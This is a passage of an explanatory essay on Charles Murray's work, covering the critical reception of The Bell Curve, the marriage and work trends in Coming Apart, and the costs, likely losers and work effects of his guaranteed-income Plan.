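Murray has often described this passage as milder than it is. When C-SPAN's interviewer read him a psychiatrist's remark about how it felt to hear people argue that black people were genetically inferior, he replied that the book had not argued this and that he had argued against it at every appearance. He told Kristol in 2014 that he and Herrnstein were agnostic about the sources of ethnic differences. In the passage, they were agnostic about how much genes contributed but said that genes probably contributed something.

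The charge of scientific racism rests partly on that judgement and partly on the book's sources. Charles Lane found in the New York Review of Books that 17 researchers in the bibliography had contributed to *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal known for defending racial hierarchy. Others had taken grants from the Pioneer Fund, which eugenicists had founded. The Southern Poverty Law Center accuses Murray of spending decades trying to rehabilitate discredited theories of IQ and heredity. Murray replied to the criticism of his sources in an afterword, saying that he and Herrnstein had drawn on more than a thousand scholars and that nearly all the articles in question had appeared in leading refereed journals.

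A scholar's funding does not make his data wrong, but at least one of the book's sources was as weak as Lane feared. For the average IQ of black Africans, the book relied mainly on an article in *Mankind Quarterly* by Richard Lynn, one of the journal's editors. Media Matters points out that the figures came from tests in South Africa under apartheid, which Herrnstein and Murray did not mention.

Scientists today reject a genetic explanation of the gap. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association found no adequate explanation for it, and even less empirical support for a genetic explanation than for cultural ones. Later evidence has further weakened the genetic explanation. William Dickens and James Flynn calculated in 2006 that black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on whites in thirty years, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Average scores in many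 countries had risen by 15 points or more over the twentieth century, which shows that environments can produce differences as large as the gap. Genetic predictors of educational success do not settle the question, because they are much less accurate when researchers apply them to people of different ancestry.

Murray has remained controversial because of *The Bell Curve*. In March 2017 students at Middlebury College in Vermont shouted him down when he came to talk about *Coming Apart*, and protesters injured the professor who was there to question him.

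### The custodial state

The last two chapters return to welfare policy. Herrnstein and Murray expected the intelligent and the rich to merge into a single class that lived apart from everyone else and feared the underclass, Murray's term for poor people who are also detached from work, marriage and law-abiding life. This new class would come to believe that the underclass could not help its condition. It would keep paying for these people but, not trusting them to spend cash wisely, would give them services instead, with more rules attached. The state would take over much of the care of their children, and police would watch their neighbourhoods more closely. Herrnstein and Murray warned that the result would be a "custodial state", which they compared to a richer, high-tech Indian reservation.

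Parts of the forecast came true. The number of people in state and federal prisons rose from about one million in 1994 to 1.6 million in 2009, and after 1996 poor families received more of their help as food stamps and medical care and less as cash. But the reasoning behind the forecast held up poorly. Congress passed the 1996 law because it believed that mothers on welfare could work, which is nearly the opposite of deciding that they were beyond help.

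Herrnstein and Murray wanted a society in which people of every ability could find a place where others valued them. Murray had already proposed in *In Pursuit* (1988), his favourite among his books, that policies be judged by whether they enable people to pursue happiness. Someone who is not especially clever, charming or diligent will rarely find satisfaction in fame or a brilliant career, but can find it as a parent, a neighbour or a member of a church. They therefore wanted to return social services, schools and policing to neighbourhoods, and to simplify laws and regulations that only clever people could navigate.

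Herrnstein and Murray also wanted to end the cash and services that went to poor women for having babies, because they thought government should not subsidize births to anyone. For people who worked but had too little ability to earn much, they accepted cash supplements to wages, like the earned income tax credit. Ten years earlier, Murray had proposed scrapping income support for everyone of working age. In *The Bell Curve* he accepted that some people will earn little through no fault of their own, and that cash interferes with their lives less than services do.

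Alterman sees a contradiction between the two books, because Murray blamed government programmes for the underclass in 1984 and low intelligence in 1994. The two explanations can be combined. Low intelligence may help explain which people had children outside marriage, and changes in welfare may help explain why more of them did so after 1965. But intelligence cannot explain the change over time, since the population did not become less intelligent between 1960 and 1990. In the Los Angeles Times (1994), the sociologist Elijah Anderson wrote that Murray had failed to examine another cause, the loss of jobs from the inner cities. This became the central dispute in Murray's next major book on class.

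### Belmont and Fishtown

In *Coming Apart: The State of White America, 1960–2010*, Murray left out race by looking almost entirely at whites. He told Kristol that he had reused a lot of material from *The Bell Curve* and that nobody had noticed, because so few people had read it.

He sorted whites aged 30 to 49 into two imaginary communities. Belmont, named after a prosperous suburb of Boston, was for people with a college degree and a professional or managerial job, or a husband or wife with one. Fishtown, named after a white working-class district of Philadelphia, was for people with no more than a high-school diploma who did manual, service or low-level office work. By 2010 about a fifth of whites in this age group belonged in Belmont and just under a third in Fishtown.

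Between 1960 and 2010, the share of people who were married fell from 94 to 83 per cent in Belmont and from 84 to 48 per cent in Fishtown. Marriage declined in both places in the 1970s, then levelled off in Belmont in the mid-1980s but kept falling in Fishtown. Work followed a similar pattern. Among men with no more than a high-school diploma, the share who neither had a job nor were looking for one rose from 3 per cent in 1968 to 12 per cent in 2008, when it was still 3 per cent among college graduates. The share of employed Fishtown men who worked fewer than 40 hours a week rose from 10 to 20 per cent.

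Fishtown had also become a smaller and more disadvantaged group, because many more people now went to college. Nearly two-thirds of whites in this age group would have qualified for Fishtown in 1960, so some of the decline may come from comparing the middle of society then with the bottom third later. Murray anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with the top 20 per cent and the bottom 30 per cent of each year's population, and the gap still widened.

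Murray blamed a loss of norms, which he traced to the reforms of the 1960s. The upper class went on marrying and working hard but stopped telling anyone else to. He offered no programme to reverse this and hoped the upper class would start preaching what it practised. A libertarian reviewer called this "plaintive moralizing", and Murray told Kristol there was a lot to be said for plaintive moralizing.

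### Norms or wages

Paul Krugman replied with an economic explanation in his New York Times column in February 2012. Adjusted for inflation, the starting wages of men with only a high school education had fallen by 23 per cent since 1973, and he argued that men who could no longer support a family had become less attractive as husbands. The sociologist William Julius Wilson had been making the same argument about black men in the inner cities since the 1980s.

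Murray answered in the Wall Street Journal the following month. White men aged 30 to 49 in working-class jobs earned an average of $33,302 in 1960 and $36,966 in 2010, both in 2010 dollars. He asked why the higher wage was not enough to marry on now if the lower one had been enough in 1960. He noted that men had kept dropping out of the labour force through the boom years of the 1990s and 2000s, when jobs were plentiful. He did not see why a man who needed money would turn down a job because it paid less than his grandfather's.

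The earnings figures refute the simplest version of the economic argument, that working-class men had become too poor to marry. But Murray's choice of years hides a large rise in earnings before 1973 and a long fall afterwards, when most of the decline in Fishtown happened. National output per person more than doubled between 1960 and 2010. A man in 2010 who earned only a tenth more than his counterpart in 1960 had fallen far behind other men, and behind many of the women he might have married, who now had wages of their own.

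*When Work Disappears* (2019), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, offered stronger evidence. They studied parts of the United States where factories faced new foreign competition, chiefly from China, between 1990 and 2014. To rule out that these places were already declining for other reasons, they predicted the growth of Chinese imports in each American industry from China's exports in the same industry to other rich countries. Where competition destroyed jobs in industries that mostly employed men, young men's earnings fell relative to women's, and fewer young people married. A larger share of mothers were unmarried, and more children lived in poor single-parent households. Job losses in industries that employed mainly women did not reduce marriage in this way. Growth in Chinese exports could not have changed moral standards in some American towns and not others,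 so in these places the loss of work came before the decline in marriage.

This shows that Murray was wrong to dismiss the labour market, but he may still be right about norms. Marriage in Fishtown was already falling in the 1970s, long before Chinese imports mattered. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson (2018) tested the reverse case, in which working-class men's wages rise. The fracking boom of the 2000s raised the pay of men without college degrees in many areas. Births then rose, both inside and outside marriage, but marriage did not increase. Marriage had increased when a coal boom raised men's wages in Appalachia in the 1970s and 1980s. Kearney and Wilson suggested that norms had changed in between, so that couples no longer saw a better wage and a baby as reasons to marry.

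By 2018 Murray thought that abolishing welfare, his own first remedy, would no longer bring back the old pressure to marry. He told Conversations with Bill Kristol that the stigma of births outside marriage had worn away, though he still believed that the reforms of the 1960s had sped up the rise in such births. He also said a carpenter was right to be angry that his pay had dropped from $18 an hour to $13 because he had to compete with illegal immigrants.

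## From abolishing welfare to a guaranteed income: In Our Hands, 2006 and 2016

In *In Our Hands: A Plan to Replace the Welfare State* (2006), Murray accepted that the government would go on spending huge sums on transfers, and proposed paying out all the money as cash grants to adult citizens. In *Losing Ground* he had wanted to end federal income support for working-age people. The new plan was a guaranteed income, close to a universal basic income, which goes to everyone regardless of need. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Case for Free Money*, the plan received little attention at the time, mostly from people on the left who already knew the idea.

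### How Murray came to it

Murray says he had long wanted to offer social democrats a compromise in which people in need would get generous help without the bureaucracy of the welfare state. Milton Friedman's negative income tax seemed to him the right basis. In the late 1980s he drafted an article proposing a revised version, then put it away because he could not make the design he wanted affordable.

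In 2003 Murray's friend Irwin Stelzer, an economist, called to say that he knew the title of Murray's next book but not its contents. Stelzer said it was time for Murray to follow Lenin and write his own *What Is To Be Done?* Murray returned to the old problem and found that government budgets had grown enough to solve it, because the money spent on the welfare state he had hoped to abolish could now pay for its replacement.

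Murray would still have preferred a government that redistributed nothing. He wrote that civil society (families, neighbours, churches, charities and other voluntary groups) would then meet the needs that government could not. He thought more than 90 per cent of people would dismiss this, and he sympathized with one of their reasons, that people are born with unequal abilities. Someone may be plain but clever, or slow but hard-working, and Murray thought such differences make life more interesting. But some people are unlucky in several ways at once, and he wrote that a society that tries to compensate them has good intentions.

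### The Plan and its price

Murray called his proposal "the Plan" for lack of a better name. Every citizen not in prison would receive $10,000 a year from the age of 21 until death, in monthly deposits to a bank account, and would have to spend about $3,000 of it on health insurance. Recipients would keep the full grant until they earned $25,000 a year. A 20 per cent surtax on earnings between $25,000 and $50,000 would take back up to half of it, so someone who earned $30,000 would repay $1,000. Only a person's own earnings would count, so a wife with no job would keep the full grant however much her husband earned.

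In exchange, a constitutional amendment would bar federal, state and local governments from providing benefits to some citizens and not to others. Social Security, Medicare (public health cover for the elderly), Medicaid, food stamps, the earned income tax credit and farm subsidies would all end. State schools, roads and the post office would stay. To keep insurance cheap, Murray also wanted insurers to charge every adult the same price for the same cover, and he wanted to repeal medical licensing laws.

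He worked out what the Plan would have cost in 2002:

| | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| $10,000 each for 202.3 million people aged 21 and over | 2,023 |
| Repayments of $5,000 each by 36.6 million people with $50,000 or more | −183 |
| Repayments averaging $1,794 by 56.0 million people with $25,000 to $50,000 | −100 |
| **Net cost of the Plan** | **1,740** |
| Means-tested programmes ended | 522 |
| Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation ended | 800 |
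| Subsidies to farms, companies and other groups ended | 63 |
| **Spending ended** | **1,385** |
| **Shortfall** | **355** |

Murray thought the shortfall would disappear without new taxes. The cost of the Plan would rise by about 1 per cent a year as the adult population grew, while the Congressional Budget Office expected spending to grow by 3.6 per cent a year on Social Security and 7.2 per cent on Medicare. He projected that the Plan and the existing system would cost the same in 2011, and that the Plan would be $549 billion a year cheaper by 2020.

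Most of that half-trillion-dollar saving would come from money the existing system would have spent on old people, not from dismissing officials. Murray held the value of the grant steady, while the benefits it replaced would have kept growing, mainly because there would be more old people and their medical care would cost more. The Claremont Review of Books objected that if medical costs continued to soar, insurance would use up most of the grant. Murray was ready to raise the grant to $10,800 if a basic policy turned out to cost $3,800. But if the grant has to follow the price of insurance, the cost of the Plan will rise by more than 1 per cent a year.

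The 2016 edition raised the grant to $13,000, with $3,000 still set aside for health insurance. *Bringing the Basic Income Back to Earth*, a review by the law professor Hemel, explains that people now repaid part of the grant as their income rose from $30,000 to $60,000, and kept $6,500 above that. Bankers Anonymous, a finance blog, reports that Murray estimated the cost at $2.58 trillion a year in 2014 dollars. In a Wall Street Journal essay that June, Murray claimed that his scheme would have been about $200 billion cheaper than the existing system in 2014 and nearly a trillion cheaper by 2020. Greenspun (2016), in *Wall Street Journal hires crackhead to analyze the economics*, quoted the claim and doubted that the amount for health care was realistic.

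### Who would lose

Low-income couples would do well under the Plan. In 2002 a Californian couple with one child and earnings of $10,000 received about $7,562 in tax credits, welfare and food stamps, plus some help in kind. The Plan would have given them $20,000.

Murray's case on pensions starts with a 21-year-old worker who invests $2,000 of his grant in a stock-market index fund every year. At 4 per cent a year after inflation, he would have about $253,000 after 45 years, enough to buy an income of about $20,500 a year for life. With the $7,000 of the grant left after health insurance, his income would be more than $27,000 a year. Someone who earned $20,000 a year throughout his working life could expect $10,992 a year from Social Security.

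Murray considered a 4 per cent return cautious because the worst 45-year period in the American record, from 1887 to 1932, had returned 4.3 per cent. But that figure is for a sum invested in 1887 and left alone. A regular saver invests much of his money later, so a crash just before he retires could leave him with a lower return. Murray replied that the saver would still have the grant, and that if the economy did that badly the government could not keep its promises on Social Security either.

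His example assumes 45 years of saving, so it does not help people who are already old. Medicare spent about $6,400 per member in 2002. A pensioner with $10,992 from Social Security would therefore have given up more than $17,000 in cash and medical care for $10,000. Murray left the cost of the transition out of his totals, though he argued that the later savings would leave plenty of room to deal with it.

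Single-parent families are the other large group that would lose under the Plan. It would pay nothing for children, and a mother under 21 would receive nothing at all. Murray conceded that single mothers with little or no earnings would be worse off. Depending on the state and the number of children, a mother would need to earn between $13,000 and $18,000 before the Plan was clearly better for her. Hemel checked the 2016 version against a poverty line of $24,216 for a parent with two children. A full-time job at the minimum wage would leave that family $10,290 short after payroll taxes. The $10,000 in cash would not quite close the gap, and the family would also have lost Medicaid and help with child care. One economist on a panel that considered an almost identical scheme asked, "And the children get nothing?", according to Ricochet.

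Murray had several answers. The father would have a grant too, and a judge could take child support straight from his bank account. A mother could share a home with relatives or friends who had grants of their own. Murray also wanted having a baby to be expensive. Under the existing system a birth brought a poor woman new benefits, whereas under the Plan she would have to pay for nappies out of money she was already receiving. He predicted a large fall in births to single teenagers. The research on AFDC makes this doubtful, and it is much more certain that children already born would lose income.

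### Would people stop working?

Murray regarded this as the most serious practical objection and described the worst case himself. Half a dozen 21-year-olds could pool their grants, rent a cottage on a cheap beach and surf for the rest of their lives at the taxpayer's expense.

In the negative income tax trials of the 1970s, a low-paid job had added little to a family's income. Murray proposed not reducing the grant until people earned too much to want to quit. Someone who earned $26,000 would have $32,800 a year after the surtax and health insurance, but only $7,000 if he stopped working. Starting the grant at 21 would help too, because people who left school at 18 would already have spent three years supporting themselves. Murray expected some people to work fewer hours and some graduates to take a year or two off, but few to leave work for good.

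The high threshold ensures that people gain financially from working, but those with $10,000 a year still need their wages less. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, measured how much this affects employment. They randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in two states and gave them $1,000 a month for three years, whatever else they earned. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. At the start, 58 per cent of the participants had a job and 57 per cent were parents, according to Pathways to Work, a federal database of employment research.

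In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients' incomes, excluding the payments, fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the control group. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the control group, so their other income fell by roughly 18 cents for each extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024) reproduced the abstract of the first version, which put the loss at about $1,500 a year and the drop in the share of people working or looking for work at 2.0 percentage points.

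These numbers support Murray's view that few people would stop working, but they give less support to his hopes for what people would do with their free time. In a talk broadcast by the Cato Institute (2016), he gave the example of his wife, who has a Yale doctorate and works unpaid for half a dozen organizations, and he expected a basic income to let millions of others do the same. Vivalt and colleagues found that other productive activities did not appear to make up for the lost work. Recipients were not significantly more likely to complete a degree, and they reported greater well-being only in the first year.

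Smaller trials have produced more favorable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from Murray's own institute, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomized trials with published results, the paper reports an average employment gain of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave money to 500 people or more, and small trials measure employment imprecisely.

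No trial has tested the Plan, because none has taken away people's existing benefits. Losing food stamps and Medicaid might push recipients to work more than they did in the trials, but a grant for life might lead them to work less than a payment they know will stop after three years. Murray assumed in his budget that tax revenue would stay the same, so even a moderate fall in earnings would widen the Plan's funding gap.

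### Continuity or reversal

Murray believed the Plan served the same purpose as his earlier work. In *A plan to replace the welfare state* (2006), he wrote that by taking over the care of people in trouble, the welfare state "drains too much of the life from life" for everyone else, because families and communities thrive only when they have important things to do. He considered this the worst thing about the welfare state, worse than its failure to keep its promises or the harm it did to the poor.

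Under the Plan, the state would hand over the money and stop managing people's lives. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Charles Murray II* (2016), Murray gave the example of a man who had spent his grant on drink by the 18th of the month. With no government office to turn to, he would have to ask a girlfriend, a brother or a church for help. They would not let him starve, but they would know another $800 was due in two weeks, and they could tell him to get his act together. Murray expected similar pressure on young men who lived off their mothers or girlfriends, since everyone would know they had an income. He called this the Doolittle effect, after the dustman in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who comes into money and finds he has to live for others.

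The Plan also avoids the problems described by the three "laws" of *Losing Ground* better than any ordinary welfare programme. Officials would have few eligibility rules to get wrong. Nobody would qualify for more by being unemployed or having a child alone, and no programme would try to change anyone's habits. Seen this way, Murray dropped his objection to how much government spent on transfers but kept his objections to how it spent the money.

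Murray had a weaker case for his promise that civil society would revive. He could point to the 1920s, when fraternal societies had 120,000 lodges and insured their members against sickness and death. Hemel asked why a basic income, which is also social insurance from the government, would not displace private help as the old programmes had. Murray would answer that a fixed grant leaves emergencies to the people nearby. That gives them a reason to help, but they might still lack the money or the will.

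Lawrence Mead, a political scientist at New York University who favours work requirements, wrote in *The Check Is in the Mail*, published in First Things, that Murray had once attacked welfare for supporting adults who neither worked nor married, but now wanted to pay them without conditions. Mead did not think better incentives would help much, because poor people were already dropping out of work and having children alone against their own interests. If they were as sensible as Murray expected them to be with a grant, he argued, few of them would have been poor for long. Mead thought stricter policing and work requirements had achieved more since the early 1990s because they made clear to people what others expected of them.

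At a symposium on the book in May 2006, Murray said, "I am not a conservative. I am a libertarian." He added that he disagreed less with Dalton Conley, a liberal sociologist who endorsed the Plan with minor changes, than with welfare reformers who wanted to supervise the poor. This explains his position but does not answer Mead's objection, which gets some support from the rise in employment after the 1996 law.

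Mead is less convincing about when Murray changed his mind. Mead dated the reversal to 1994 and *The Bell Curve*, in which he found the idea that society should guarantee an income to the least able. But that book accepted only wage supplements for people who worked, and Murray's draft on the negative income tax was several years older. The draft was never published, and its date depends on what Murray wrote about it in 2005. If he remembered correctly, he was considering a guaranteed income within about five years of *Losing Ground*, and *The Bell Curve* cannot have been the turning point, although his reading about IQ may already have influenced the draft.

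Murray reversed himself on one point. In 1984 he was content for cities and states to run their own welfare programmes, but the amendment he proposed in 2006 would have made such programmes unconstitutional.

### Automation as a new reason

In his 2006 essay Murray warned that "the falling value of a strong back and the rising value of brains" would create a class society, as he had argued in *The Bell Curve*. The first edition of *In Our Hands* was not about disappearing jobs, but by 2016 he expected jobs to disappear. In the opening of his Wall Street Journal essay, reprinted in Afflictor's *It Represents Our Best Hope To Revitalize American Civil Society*, he called a basic income "our only hope" for dealing with "a coming labor market unlike any in human history".

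He explained why on Conversations with Bill Kristol that August. A program built by a Google subsidiary had just beaten one of the world's leading Go players four games to one. Its makers had given it only the rules and a stock of past games, and it had improved by playing millions more against itself. Murray thought such programs would soon take over medical diagnosis and many other jobs that require limited but demanding judgement. He also expected driverless vehicles to put about four million people out of work, probably within ten years.

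Murray's libertarian friends reminded him that people had made such predictions for two hundred years and had always been wrong. "This time it's different," he told his Cato Institute audience. When cars replaced carriages, somebody had to drive and repair them, but he could not see what new work driverless cars would create. He argued that retraining would not help and that people would have to find satisfaction in a mixture of paid and unpaid work. He told Kristol that artificial intelligence had "pushed" him towards a basic income, but he had proposed one ten years earlier, so it can only have strengthened his support. He told the Cato audience that reviving civil society was probably still his main reason.

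Ten years later, the forecast about drivers has proved much too early. Driverless taxis operate in several American cities, but millions of Americans still drive for a living. Murray was more accurate about what computers would be able to do. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Richards (2026) grants that in skilled hands AI can draft legal briefs, debug code and diagnose medical images.

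Mass unemployment would also undermine the Plan as Murray designed it. He had promised that the grant and a minimum-wage job together would end involuntary poverty, and he answered the surfers by arguing that a wage would be too good to give up. His budget relied on repayments from everyone who earned more than a modest amount. If millions of people could find no work, many would have to live on $10,000 a year, and the government would collect less in taxes and repayments to fund the grant.

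Technology executives have since proposed larger schemes. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that Elon Musk wants a government-funded "Universal High Income" and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed giving people a share in the productivity that AI generates. Richards rejects such schemes. He argues that their supporters wrongly assume that the amount of work is fixed, and points out that 41 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now. He thinks Murray's version "may be the best" because it would replace existing programmes, but expects that Washington would add a basic income to them instead. Murray has opposed such an addition. In *Guaranteed income as a replacement for the welfare state* (2008), he argued that no country could afford a large guaranteed income on top of its existing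 programmes, and in 2016 he wrote that one added to the existing system would be "as destructive as its critics fear".
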